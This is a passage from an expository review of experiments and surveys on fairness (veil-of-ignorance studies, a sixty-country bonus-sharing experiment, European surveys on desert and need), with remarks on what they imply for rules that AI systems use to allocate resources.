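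Schokkaert and Tarroux also report that people behind the veil choose differently from people with no stake. In one study, respondents compared lists of incomes for five regions of an imaginary country called Alfaland. Some judged as outside observers, and others imagined an equal chance of living in each region. The observers were generally more likely to approve of moving income from a richer region to a poorer one, though students in Israel were an exception. In another study, students compared two firms that planned to hire graduates at different salaries, and the pattern of answers again differed between those behind the veil and the observers. Only 10% to 13% of the students in this second study followed the axioms of expected utility theory, on which Harsanyi's argument for maximisation depends.

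The same gap appeared outside the classroom, in a survey of 300 people in the Barcelona area about the value of treating different illnesses. Outside observers cared more about preventing deaths than people behind the veil did. Both methods are meant to remove bias, but they lead to different answers, so a developer who wants an impartial rule for an AI has to decide whether to ask people who might end up in any of the positions or outside observers, who won't be affected.

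### Nine patients and one oxygen supply

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven other experiments with more than 6,000 people and found that the veil made people more willing to sacrifice one person for the sake of several. The veil group first said what they would want for themselves if they were equally likely to be anyone affected. They then answered the ordinary moral question without a veil, and the researchers compared these answers with those of people who had skipped the exercise.

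*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes one of the dilemmas, in which a hospital is short of oxygen after an earthquake and can save nine people by taking one other patient off oxygen. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten has a 1/10 chance of living if the patient keeps the oxygen and 9/10 if the hospital takes it away. People who had thought about these odds were more likely to say they would take the patient off oxygen, and judged doing so more moral.

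This result does not support Harsanyi over Rawls. Rawls's maximin rule ranks both choices equally in the oxygen case, because the worst outcome is death either way. Buchak's rule with squared weights gives 81/100 for saving the nine and 1/100 for saving the one, so a very cautious person would save the nine, as would someone maximising expected utility. The consideration against saving the nine is the belief that a doctor should not take oxygen from a patient who is already using it.

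The researchers also asked participants in the United States to choose between a charity that could cure two people in India of blindness for $200 and one that could cure a single American. The veil group considered a 2/3 chance of being one of the Indians and a 1/3 chance of being the American (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020, *Want to be fair?*), and was more likely to choose the Indian charity. The researchers picked one participant at random and sent a real $200 to the charity that person had chosen.

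To check whether any exercise with probabilities would have had the same effect, the researchers used a dilemma about a self-driving car that must either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and a comparison group imagined a 9 in 10 chance. Both groups did the same kind of arithmetic, but only the veil group had an equal chance of being each person. The veil group later gave more support to a car that would save the nine. However, the comparison group had just imagined probably being in the car, which may have pushed its judgement the other way, so the difference could overstate the effect of impartial thinking. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, favour an explanation based on perspective, in which showing people both the passenger's and the pedestrians' side may be enough to produce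 the effect.

During the first peak of COVID-19 in the United States, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, tested the method on a dilemma that hospitals feared they would soon face. A hospital had one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. The veil group imagined a 50% chance of being each patient. If the older patient gets the ventilator, the two live to 80 and 25, an average of 52.5 years. If the younger one gets it, they live to 65 and 80, an average of 72.5. Maximin also supports giving it to the younger patient if it applies to whole lives, because the shorter life then lasts 65 years instead of 25. The competing rule, "first come, first served", would give it to the older patient.

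In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 people after exclusions, 61% of the veil group said giving the ventilator to the younger patient was morally acceptable, compared with 53% of controls. The difference came entirely from participants over 30.

| Age of participant | Controls who accepted it | Veil group who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

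Huang and colleagues conclude that the veil eliminated self-serving bias among older people. The direction of the change supports this, but the last figure comes from only 37 participants, and it falls to 55% when everyone who failed a comprehension check is included. Age still mattered behind the veil. When participants said what they would want for themselves, 83% of the youngest group and 62% of the oldest wanted the doctor to choose the younger patient.

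Across all ages, 77% wanted that for themselves, but only 61% then called it morally acceptable. Some people evidently distinguished between a gamble they would take and a decision a doctor is morally allowed to make. An automated triage system based only on choices behind the veil would not account for that distinction.

### Why one veil leads to three rules

Behind a veil, Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups mostly chose a floor constraint, the British participants mostly chose to help the worst-off, and the people in the moral dilemmas moved towards choosing the largest total. The experiments offered different options, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

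The students could choose a floor constraint, but participants choosing a rule for the AI assistant could not. In the earlier example with four policies, suppose that only A and C are available. The poorest person gets 4 under A and 15 under C, while the average is 40 under A and 25 under C. Someone who wants a floor of 10 has to choose C and will look like a supporter of maximin. Someone who uses Buchak's squared weights will choose A, which scores 21.5 to C's 20, and will look like a maximiser. Both would have chosen B if it had been available. Some of the participants who told the assistant to help the worst-off may therefore have wanted only a decent minimum for everyone. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed rules and rules that give every player equal help. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, they describe their work as a proof of concept for a process.

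Few people choose strict maximin when equality is expensive and a low share does little harm. In the Mannheim experiment, an even split would have destroyed a third of the money, and only 14% of students behaved as maximin requires. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang repeated that design at National Taiwan University and added a task. After choosing a division behind the veil, students earned 30 units for each on-screen slider they moved to exactly the right position. The divisions ranged from 240 units for one student and none for the other to 80 for each.

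When the division had no effect on the task, 14% of the Taiwanese students chose 80 each. In another version, anyone with less than 75 units lost the numerical scale that showed the slider's position, and 54% chose 80 each. During practice, students had completed about 12.7 sliders with the scale and 5.6 without it. The average student could therefore expect about 461 units in total from the even split and about 395 from the most unequal one, which made maximin the better choice even for people who did not mind risk.

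Teng and colleagues designed the task to represent what Rawls called primary goods, things such as rights, opportunities and income that people need whatever their plans in life. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out, Rawls applied his maximin argument only to such goods. The Taiwanese result supports his view that people become much more cautious when a low share also deprives them of the means to do well later. It gives less support to maximin as a moral principle, since two thirds of those who chose the even split were also maximising their own expected utility. The result suggests that people may accept a much stricter rule from an AI that allocates school places or medical care than from one that allocates small bonuses.

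The chance of ending up at the bottom also varied. It was one in four in the tree-harvesting game and at most one in ten in the students' practice rounds, where the five income classes had probabilities of 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10%, according to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026). People who choose a rule partly to insure against a bad outcome have less reason to do so when that outcome is less likely.

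Dilemmas about lives differ from those about incomes because death is all or nothing. A rule can take a little income from a rich person and give it to a poor one, so the rule that produces the largest total may not be the one that does most for the worst-off. In most of the life-and-death dilemmas, somebody dies whatever is chosen, and only the number of deaths changes. Many people would save the larger number even without a veil. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about intensive care for newborn babies, the overwhelming majority of respondents would send a lifeboat to five people rather than to one.

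The students also had to agree as a group, while the participants in the AI and dilemma experiments chose alone. People who must agree unanimously have a reason to compromise, and the floor constraint was the compromise on the students' list. But most of the students had ranked it first before any discussion, so the options offered probably explain more of the difference than the need to agree does. Greene told Suttie that he hoped the veil would have an even stronger effect in groups. An experiment that offered both individuals and groups a floor constraint for an AI assistant would test both ideas.

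Results from one country may not carry over to another. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment in which groups of five voted on changes that gave some members more money and took nothing from anyone. Behind the veil, participants rejected such changes in about 5% of comparisons in Taiwan and 20% in Russia. When people knew their positions, the rejection rate reached 28% in China but about 7% in the United States. Support for strict maximin varies too. In a large and diverse German sample, 40% chose the maximin division, 50% preferred equal shares and 10% sought the largest total.

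### Language models behind the veil

Researchers have begun to put language models in the participants' place. *NormCoRe* adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment to groups of AI agents. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues gave four open-source models survey questions about income, social mobility and migration in which the model did not know its future position. Of these models, phi4 tended towards equality, while gemma3 favoured the largest total or accepted more risk.

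Giving a model a list of options can also change its answers. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, which did not use a veil, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that some models behaved very differently when they chose from a list of divisions than when they had to produce one themselves.

A veil works on people because they might have to live with the worst position. A model that answers a survey will not receive any of the incomes it chooses between, so its ignorance is only stipulated in the instructions. Its answers may help predict how it would divide resources, but they are poor evidence of what people would accept. A developer who used phi4 as a stand-in for the public would also probably get a more equal rule than one who used gemma3 for the same public.

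## How people in sixty countries divide a bonus

People behind a veil of ignorance may choose a rule that helps the poor in order to protect themselves, but spectators keep none of the money they divide. In the largest spectator experiment so far, more than 65,000 people in 60 countries each decided whether one of two workers should keep a $6 bonus. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study, *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), on 7 September 2026. The study found that how the winner got the money matters much more to people than whether sharing it wastes some. Participants disagreed most about whether luck is a fair reason for one worker to have more, and the usual answer differed between Canada and China.

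### Six dollars and two workers

The polling company Gallup recruited the spectators in 2018 through its World Poll, which interviews representative samples of each country's population. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), a set of draft slides about the project, reports at least 1,000 participants per country and larger samples in Russia, India and China. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. They had already done the work, and their pay, apart from a small fee, depended on the spectator's decision.

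A computer assigned each spectator to one of three versions of the experiment. In the luck version, a lottery had given one worker $6 and the other nothing. In the merit version, the $6 had gone to the more productive worker. The costly version also used a lottery, but the loser received only half of any money taken from the winner. Spectators knew all this when they decided, and each decision set the pay of a different real pair. The researchers planned for 20,000 people per version in the project's 2019 registration, *Fairness Across the World*, and posted their analysis plan before opening the data.

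| Version | Leave as it is | Move some | Equalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 |
| Merit | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 |
| Costly | $6 and $0 | $3.60 and $1.20 | $2 and $2 |
| Gini coefficient | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The middle option has a Gini coefficient of (4.50 − 1.50) / 6 = 0.5 in the first two versions and (3.60 − 1.20) / 4.80 = 0.5 in the costly one. Each column has the same coefficient in every version, so the researchers could compare average coefficients between versions directly.

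In the costly version, redistributing the bonus reduces the total from $6 to $4.80 or $4, so some rules for sharing out resources lead to different choices. A maximiser would leave the bonus alone. Someone who wanted each worker to get at least $1 and then the highest average would choose the middle option, and someone following maximin would equalise. In the luck version, every option adds up to $6, so a maximiser would have no preference.

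Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper account of the working paper, gives average Gini coefficients of 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for merit and 0.417 for the costly version. Compared with luck, merit raised the average by 85% and the cost raised it by 14%. Mercer (2026), in *Merit or luck?*, gives the same percentages for the published paper and warns that the 85% is the average increase in the gaps participants left, not the share of participants who supported unequal pay.

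The effect of merit (0.312) was about six times as large as the effect of cost (0.051). In the 2020 slides, the effect of merit was smaller (0.259) and the effect of cost was almost the same, so merit had a much larger effect in both versions of the analysis. This is awkward for economists who treat lost efficiency as the main argument for tolerating inequality, though the experiment tested only one kind of loss. The workers had already finished their task, so they couldn't respond to redistribution by working less. Spectators who would waste $2 to make two strangers equal might redistribute less if they expected the strangers to stop working.

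The design came from an earlier study in which Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden asked Americans and Norwegians to make the same kind of decision. Americans left larger gaps in all three versions. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, reports that merit raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway. The cost had no significant effect on Americans and only a weak one on Norwegians. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats and differed mainly because the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians.

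In the larger study's 2020 slides, Norway had one of the four largest merit effects of all 60 countries, well ahead of the United States. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists, said in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that Norway "isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country". Norwegians can be mostly meritocratic and still be more egalitarian than Americans, but the order of the two countries' merit effects did reverse between the studies. Small differences between countries in experiments like these may not reappear in later studies.

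### Inferring types from groups

Each spectator made one decision in one version, which isn't enough to classify them. A spectator who equalises in the luck version could be an egalitarian, who would equalise in every case, or a meritocrat, who would have let a more productive worker keep the bonus. The researchers instead estimate how common each type is in a population.

Random assignment makes this possible because the people in the luck version and the people in the merit version differ only by chance, so each group's behaviour indicates what the other group would have done in the same version. Let a_L be the share who leave a gap in the luck version and a_M the share who leave one in the merit version. The review by Almås and colleagues defines the types as follows.

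| Type | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| Egalitarians | 1 − a_M |
| Libertarians | a_L |
| Meritocrats | a_M − a_L |

For example, suppose 37 of 100 people leave a gap in the luck version and 73 of 100 do so in the merit version. The 27 who equalise even in the merit version are egalitarians, and the 37 who accept a lottery result are libertarians. Presumably about 37 people in the merit group would also have accepted a lottery result, which leaves 36 of the 73 as meritocrats. Those 36 can't be identified individually, because no one in the merit group faced a lottery.

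These numbers are close to the published ones. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports from the published paper that 37% of people worldwide are meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians (the total is 101% because of rounding). Il Sole 24 Ore gives different shares: about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians. These shares are inconsistent with the newspaper's own Gini coefficients. If fewer than 20% of spectators had left a gap in the luck version, the average coefficient for that version could not have exceeded 0.20, even if all of them had left the full $6 with the winner, but the newspaper gives 0.366.

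Rutar's shares only just pass this test. If 37% left a gap and the average was 0.366, nearly all of them must have left the whole bonus rather than chosen the middle option. The paper may also weight countries differently when it calculates the averages and the shares. The shares are best read as rough proportions.

The method also assumes that everyone who accepts a gap caused by luck would accept one caused by performance. Somebody could accept only the gap caused by luck, because a lottery gives both workers the same chance while a productivity contest favours the talented. If 5% of people thought so, the method would count them as libertarians in one group and as egalitarians in the other, and the estimate for meritocrats would be five points too low.

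Careless answers have a similar effect. Someone who picks one of the three options at random leaves a gap two times out of three, whatever the version. If a tenth of the spectators did this, they would add about seven percentage points to the libertarian share, three to the egalitarian share and none to the meritocratic share. A country where more people misunderstood the question would therefore look less meritocratic than it is.

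Researchers can classify individuals if each person makes several decisions, but many people then fit none of the types. In an experiment with American MBA students, 9.9% were egalitarians, 23.2% were libertarians, 22.7% were meritocrats, and the other 44.3% matched no type. Many of this last group were weak meritocrats, who moved more money when luck had caused the gap but still let the lucky worker keep an advantage. The sixty-country method has no category for such people, because its three shares always add up to 100%.

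The MBA students also left larger gaps than the average American and responded more strongly when redistribution wasted money. Future managers will often decide how a company's bonus software works. A rule that seems reasonable to them may allow more inequality, and give more weight to efficiency, than staff would choose.

### Canada, China and the countries in between

Meritocrats are most common in rich Western countries. Rutar reports that they make up an estimated 70% of Canadians, 68% of Australians and 65% of Italians. The largest shares of libertarians are in China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%). A large majority in Norway evened out gaps caused by luck, while a large majority in China left them alone. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study, adds that most people in India also opposed redistributing gains from luck.

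A country's share of meritocrats follows its national income fairly closely. In the 2022 review, the correlation between that share and the logarithm of income per head was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. Culture seems to matter as well. According to Rutar, moving from the most collectivist to the most individualist end of the scale is associated with a share of meritocrats 40 percentage points higher and a share of libertarians 30 points lower. These correlations don't establish the cause. Growing up under institutions that reward performance may lead people to think such rewards fair, or people may build those institutions because they already hold that view.

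The division between Western and other countries is also less clear than the summaries suggest. In the 2020 slides, Jordan and Egypt were among the five countries that accepted the least inequality due to luck, and merit had a larger effect in Egypt, Turkey and Jordan than in the United States. Germany and Spain ranked in the lower half for the effect of merit, below Ethiopia, Rwanda and Iran.

Countries can also have a small merit effect for different reasons. In China, people left large gaps in both versions. In Bangladesh, the gaps people left in the merit version were the smallest of any country, but their gaps in the luck version were larger than in most countries. A population like that contains many egalitarians and many libertarians but few meritocrats, and its average would not show this disagreement.

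Only 37% of people worldwide are meritocrats, but about 73% would let a gap based on performance stand, and about 63% would equalise one based on luck. If the world voted on the two questions separately, a majority would side with the meritocrats both times, against the egalitarians on performance and the libertarians on luck.

A vote in China would have a different result, because 71% of the population would let the lucky winner keep the money. An international organisation that wrote the worldwide majority's rule into a payment system would impose it on the majority in China, Vietnam and Uganda. If it used a different rule in each country, two people in the same situation would get different amounts depending on where they lived.

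### Leaving the money where it is

The result for China has puzzled some researchers, since Chinese governments selected officials by examination for more than a thousand years. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that many Chinese participants leave the gap in place because they are reluctant to interfere, not because they approve of it. Changing strangers' pay means taking responsibility for the result. When an experiment starts by giving one worker everything and the other nothing, people who prefer not to act make the same choice as people who are content with extreme inequality.

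An experiment tested this by varying the starting split. Students at elite universities in China and France divided 12 units of money between a winner and a loser. Half started from a split of 12 and 0, and half from 7 and 5. If the Chinese students liked large gaps, they should have left the first split alone but had no special reason to leave the second. They left both alone more often than the French students did.

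Among the students who changed the initial split, the Chinese ones did distinguish between merit and luck. When the split started at 12 and 0, they gave the loser about as much as the French students did. Reluctance to change the split was strongest among Chinese students from working-class and farming families, and absent among those whose families had close ties to private business. Belguise and colleagues conclude that many Chinese people do not feel it is their place to make such decisions.

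The two starting splits alone cannot establish this, because a libertarian who thinks that whatever the workers first received is fair would leave 7 and 5 alone for the same reason as 12 and 0. Belguise and colleagues therefore also used cases with mixed evidence of merit, such as a contest in which the workers had unequal opportunities. The Chinese students reacted to these as much as the French did, which is better evidence against libertarianism. The comparison among students who changed the split is weaker, because it leaves out any real libertarians along with everyone else who kept the original split, so the remaining students are bound to look more meritocratic.

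Surveys support the idea that the Chinese public does see a moral difference between luck and merit. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a comparison with the United States and Germany in which people in China rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Their views on fairness were similar to Americans', and they supported redistribution about as much as Germans did. Answering a survey doesn't change anyone's pay, so people who are reluctant to interfere can still say what they think.

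Other experiments suggest a real difference in values. Urban (2025), in *Fair or Unfair?*, reports on more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway who could redistribute a reward between two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were far more inclined to equalise. But people in Shanghai who were reluctant to interfere with adults' pay could be equally reluctant with children's, so the result doesn't settle whether values differ. Tungodden raised another possibility in the interview with Science Norway. Some cultures don't believe in luck, because they see meaning in everything that happens, so a lottery may not seem to them like an arbitrary way to pick a winner.

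The wording of the options can have a large influence too. Belguise and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more people chose not to redistribute when that option was more prominent. In the sixty-country study, "leave it as it is" came first on the list. The same thing could happen with an AI that proposes a division and asks people to approve or change it. If users in one country rarely change a proposal, the developer may conclude that they agree with it when they only dislike overruling it.

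### The same ideal with different facts

The spectators knew whether luck or performance had produced the gap. In ordinary life people have to guess, so two meritocrats can disagree about a tax if one thinks the rich mostly worked for their money and the other thinks they mostly inherited it. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarises a comment article in which Cappelen and Tungodden call this an important reason why people with the same ideal disagree about redistribution.

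The sixty-country study measured these beliefs separately. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed, for example, that the rich are richer mainly because they have had more luck, or that higher taxes would make the rich work and invest less. Worldwide, people thought luck contributed more than merit to the inequality around them. They disagreed more about the cost of redistribution. In the 2020 slides, people in richer countries were more likely to attribute inequality to background factors such as luck, inborn ability and family opportunities, although these countries also had the most meritocrats. Many people there evidently believe that performance should decide who gets more but currently does not.

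According to the slides, people's beliefs about inequality did not correlate with how they divided the bonus, but both were linked to their political views. People who divided the bonus more equally wanted more redistribution, and so did people who attributed wealth to luck, family background, crime or selfishness. In most countries, people considered existing inequality unfair and wanted the government to reduce it, though the United States was the most striking exception.

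In *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (2022), Cappelen and colleagues found that meritocrats lean towards equal shares when they do not know what caused a gap, probably because an equal split rules out the worst mistake. Suppose a meritocrat thinks the better worker should get all $6 and is 70% sure that the winner was the better one. If she leaves it all with the winner, she has a 30% chance of being wrong by $6, whereas if she splits it evenly, she is certain to be wrong, but only by $3.

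Her average mistake is $1.80 if she leaves the money alone and $3 if she splits it. But if large mistakes bother her disproportionately, she might compare the squares of the errors. Leaving the money alone then scores 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 and splitting it scores 9, so she splits it, and an observer who saw only that decision would take her for an egalitarian. By that standard, she would have to be more than 75% sure before she let the winner keep everything.

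Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that meritocrats can act like egalitarians or libertarians because of errors in reasoning. Those who ignore new evidence about a case often act like egalitarians, while those who ignore how common luck is in general often act like libertarians. For example, suppose 80% of a company's bonuses are due to luck, and a performance report that is right 80% of the time marks one bonus as earned. Out of 100 bonuses, such reports would correctly mark 16 of the 20 earned ones as earned and wrongly mark 16 of the 80 lucky ones the same way, so the chance that this bonus was earned is 50%. A meritocrat who ignores the report would put the chance at 20% and want to divide the bonus equally, while one who ignores how common luck is at the company would put it at 80% and accept the inequality.

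If an automated system pays staff by performance but they cannot see how it measured their work, they may demand equal pay even if most of them believe in paying by merit. Explaining the measurements might persuade some of them, although Mercer notes that the sixty-country study did not test whether an explanation makes employees accept a pay gap. An explanation could also make staff less willing to accept the gap if it showed that the measurements were mostly noise.

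### From two workers to a society

Fehr and Wu doubt that decisions about two people, and the fixed types that researchers infer from them, carry over to whole societies, but there is some evidence that they do. In the United States and five European countries, researchers found large differences in support for taxes and transfers between people who had behaved as egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in experimental games. These differences appeared in all income groups and political camps. Beliefs about merit strongly predicted the views of meritocrats and had less influence on the others. This fits the theory, because only meritocrats need to know where the money came from.

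In the sixty-country data, people from more unequal societies left larger gaps between the two workers' shares. The published paper also links both fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality to how much governments redistribute. But these are correlations, and people may get used to the inequality they live with. If so, the experiment would be measuring the effects of a country's institutions, and its results would be a poor reason to keep them.

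Considerable evidence supports the objection to fixed types. The 2022 review describes a study of Norwegian schoolchildren in which most fifth-graders were egalitarians, but most students from seventh grade on were meritocrats. Adults change as well. People who had been unemployed were less willing to recognise what others had earned, and people who had lost a tournament later gave more to losers in similar contests. Someone who accepts a performance-based rule while she is doing well at work may reject it after losing her job. A developer who asked users about fairness only when they signed up could not assume their answers would still hold years later.

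With only two workers, the sixty-country study also could not distinguish strict equality from maximin, the rule of doing as much as possible for the person with least. Even in the costly version, equalising raised the loser's pay from nothing to $2, so no spectator had to make the poorer worker worse off to make shares equal. The 27% classed as egalitarians may therefore include many people who favour maximin and would drop equality if it made the poorer person worse off.

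The experiment also defined merit narrowly, as producing more than the other worker. The spectators heard nothing about effort, talent or unequal chances to prepare. A person who thinks that people deserve rewards for effort might have left the bonus unequal because they assumed the more productive worker had tried harder. The spectators also did not know whether either worker was poor or ill, so need could not affect their decisions. Attitude surveys cover need more directly.

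A minority that rejects a rule can still matter. Fehr and Wu point out that concerns about fairness affect markets, politics and organisations even when only some people have them, for example when workers work less hard after a pay cut they consider unfair. In the sixty-country estimates, about 27% of people would equalise a bonus even if it was won by performance. If a quarter of a company's staff worked less hard because they objected to its bonus rule, the company might lose more than it gained by rewarding the best performers.

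## What people say about need: surveys and vaccine priorities

The bonus experiments left out need. When researchers ask about it, most Europeans say that a fair society takes care of poor people, and most also say that it rewards hard work. They disagree more about who deserves help, and few consistently put other people's basic needs first when that conflicts with their other aims.

### Four statements about a fair society

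In 2018 and 2019, interviewers for the European Social Survey asked representative samples of people in many countries how much they agreed with four statements that all began "A society is fair when". People answered on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The table takes the wording from *Basic Social Justice Orientations (BSJO) Scale*, published by the German social science institute GESIS, and the results for 27 countries from the European Social Survey's *Justice and Fairness in Europe*.

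| Principle | A society is fair when … | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | "income and wealth are equally distributed among all people" | From 23% in Norway to 78% in Portugal |
| Desert | "hard-working people earn more than others" | From almost 70% in the Czech Republic to over 90% in Austria |
| Need | it takes care of "those who are poor and in need", whatever they give back | At least half in every country except the Czech Republic |
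| Entitlement | "people from families with high social status enjoy privileges in their lives" | At most 30%, in Slovakia |

Europeans disagree far more about equality than about desert. A majority agreed with the equality statement in 13 of the 27 countries, but a majority disagreed only in Norway and the Netherlands. In the countries with the least support for the need statement, people were more often undecided than opposed. Entitlement had few supporters anywhere, and a majority rejected it in 23 countries.

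The wording explains part of this pattern. Someone who would pay hard workers 5% more and someone who would pay them ten times as much can both agree with the desert statement. The need statement leaves open how much care people should get and who should pay for it. The equality statement is much stricter. It rules out any difference in income or wealth, so many people who would like smaller gaps could reasonably reject it.

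Respondents also saw and judged the actual pre-tax earnings of the poorest and richest tenth of full-time workers in their country. The great majority thought the lowest incomes unfairly low, while opinions about the highest were more mixed. People in countries with wider pay gaps thought low pay more unfair. The size of the gap accounted for 45% of the variation between countries in judgments of low pay, but only 4% in judgments of top pay. People therefore seem to care more about how little the poorest workers earn than about how much the richest do, much like the students who wanted an income floor with no upper limit. But the poorest workers in this question had full-time jobs, so respondents may have thought they deserved more pay as well as needed it.

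Desert and need are both popular, so many people must support both. If 80% of a population agree with one statement and 70% with another, at least 50% agree with both. Van Hootegem (2022), in *Balancing equality, equity and need*, examined which principles people supported together in the same survey, with 49,519 respondents from 29 countries. A statistical model grouped respondents who gave similar answers.

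| Group | Equality | Desert | Need | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralists | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Selectivists | No | Yes | Yes | 29% |
| Meritocrats | No | Yes | No | 23% |
| Prioritarians | Moderately | No | Yes | 7% |

About 69% of respondents therefore belonged to a group that supports both desert and need. None of the model's groups supported only equality or only need. These shares depend on how many groups the researcher allows. Van Hootegem chose four because adding a fifth or sixth improved the fit only slightly.

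The pluralists' answers, taken literally, contradict each other, because hard workers can't earn more than others in a society where everyone has the same income. Van Hootegem suggests they may prefer different principles in different situations. Some may also have agreed with any statement that sounded decent. A developer who learned that 40% of users support all three principles still wouldn't know how to divide a fixed budget when the principles conflict.

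The combinations of principles people support vary by region. In Mediterranean and many eastern European countries, about 79% of people support both desert and need, and most of them support equality too. In a north-western group that includes Scandinavia, Germany and the United Kingdom, about 73% support both, but most of these people reject equality. In several central and eastern European countries, only about 40% support both, and 52% support desert alone. Van Hootegem expected each country's welfare system to explain these differences, but neither total social spending nor the share of it reserved for the poor predicted which group a country belonged to. With only 29 countries, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

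The International Social Survey Programme, which runs surveys on several continents, has asked respondents in its inequality module how important various things should be in deciding what people earn, including how well they do the job and whether they have children to support. Respondents have generally put performance first, though many also want children to count. This suggests that people outside Europe also consider both what people deserve and what they need. But people give more weight to what others deserve when the question is about pay, so these answers are a poor guide to how they would distribute medicine or aid.

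People's circumstances also affect their answers. *Equity, equality or need* (Reeskens and van Oorschot, 2013) analysed an earlier round of the European survey, which covered pensions and unemployment benefits. Better-off people preferred contribution-based benefits over equal ones, while worse-off people were more inclined to favour need. Countries differed little on unemployment benefits, but people in countries with generous welfare spending were less keen on basing pensions on contributions. Support for need therefore partly reflects self-interest, which is the bias that a veil of ignorance is meant to remove.

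### Who counts as deserving help

People who agree that a fair society looks after the needy can still disagree about whether an unemployed neighbour should get any money. In *Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000), the sociologist Wim van Oorschot described five criteria that people use to decide such cases.

| Criterion | People are readier to help someone who … |
|---|---|
| Control | did not cause their own hardship |
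| Attitude | seems grateful and cooperative |
| Reciprocity | has contributed in the past or probably will in future |
| Identity | seems to belong to the same community as they do |
| Need | is in greater hardship |

Only the last criterion measures how badly off a person is. A man who loses his job when his factory closes may owe the same rent as one who quit after an argument, but many people would rather help the first.

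These criteria help to explain a ranking in van Oorschot's *Making the Difference in Social Europe* (2006), which used a 1999–2000 survey of 23 European countries. People were most concerned about the elderly, closely followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants. Nobody can avoid growing old, and most old people have worked or raised children, so they do well on both control and reciprocity. Immigrants may seem to do badly on identity and past contributions, however poor they are.

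The order was much the same across countries and social groups, which makes it one of the more stable findings about public opinion on welfare. But respondents reported how concerned they were about each group's living conditions, which is different from judging what the group should get. Someone might worry most about pensioners because she thinks the state neglects them. The ranking also compares whole groups, so it cannot predict how people would choose between a wealthy pensioner and a destitute migrant.

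A US experiment measured the role of effort more directly. In *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025), people from the top and bottom fifths of the income distribution decided how much money to move from a real entrepreneur earning more than $100,000 to a real person earning less than $10,000. They moved less if the poor person worked less than six hours a day. This had a larger effect than any other characteristic in the experiment, including how hard the entrepreneur worked, and the effect was about the same for rich and poor participants.

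Even so, the reduction was only about four percentage points of the entrepreneur's money. A short working day is also an imperfect sign of low effort, because some people can't find more work and others are ill or look after children. The effect might have been larger if participants had known the person was choosing to work less.

In their wider review of research on redistribution, Grimalda and colleagues also find that rich members of ethnic majorities hold back redistribution that would benefit poor minorities. They warn that most of this research comes from the United States and other Western countries.

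The need statement in the European survey covers the poor regardless of what they give back. Many people who agree with it may still want conditions when they consider an actual claimant. Van Hootegem and three co-authors analysed a 2014 survey of 1,901 Belgians that included questions about policies that use negative incentives to push unemployed people into work. People who supported need as a principle were more in favour of these policies, as were those who supported desert and those who blamed the unemployed for their situation.

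People who agree that benefits should depend on need can use that principle to support either generous or restrictive policies. One person may mean that everybody who is poor should get help, and might want to raise the payments. Another may mean that only the poor should get it, and might want the state to investigate more claims to check who qualifies.

People can also disagree about what a need is. The philosopher David Miller argues that needs go beyond survival to whatever people require for a minimally decent life in their own society, so a phone might be a need in one country and a luxury in another. Indonesian villagers, for instance, have their own idea of poverty, which doesn't depend only on household spending. Somebody has to settle such questions before an automated system can apply a need rule, and most of the people who endorsed need in the survey have never had to settle them.

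### Weighing need against other claims

Survey respondents give up nothing by answering and can agree with every principle, so some experiments present cases where the principles conflict. In one, reported in *Doing Rawls Justice* (Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, 2003), 667 students at two universities in Houston advised an imaginary society they did not belong to. They rated nine income distributions from 0 ("very bad") to 10 ("very good"). The average income was $32,000, $42,000 or $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth.

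The students also learned whether effort and ability explained 10%, 50% or 90% of people's incomes, and whether the poverty line was $10,000 or $15,000. Raising the line to $15,000 put the poorest fifth in poverty in the three most unequal distributions without changing their incomes. If students rated these three lower when the line was higher, the reason had to be need, not inequality.

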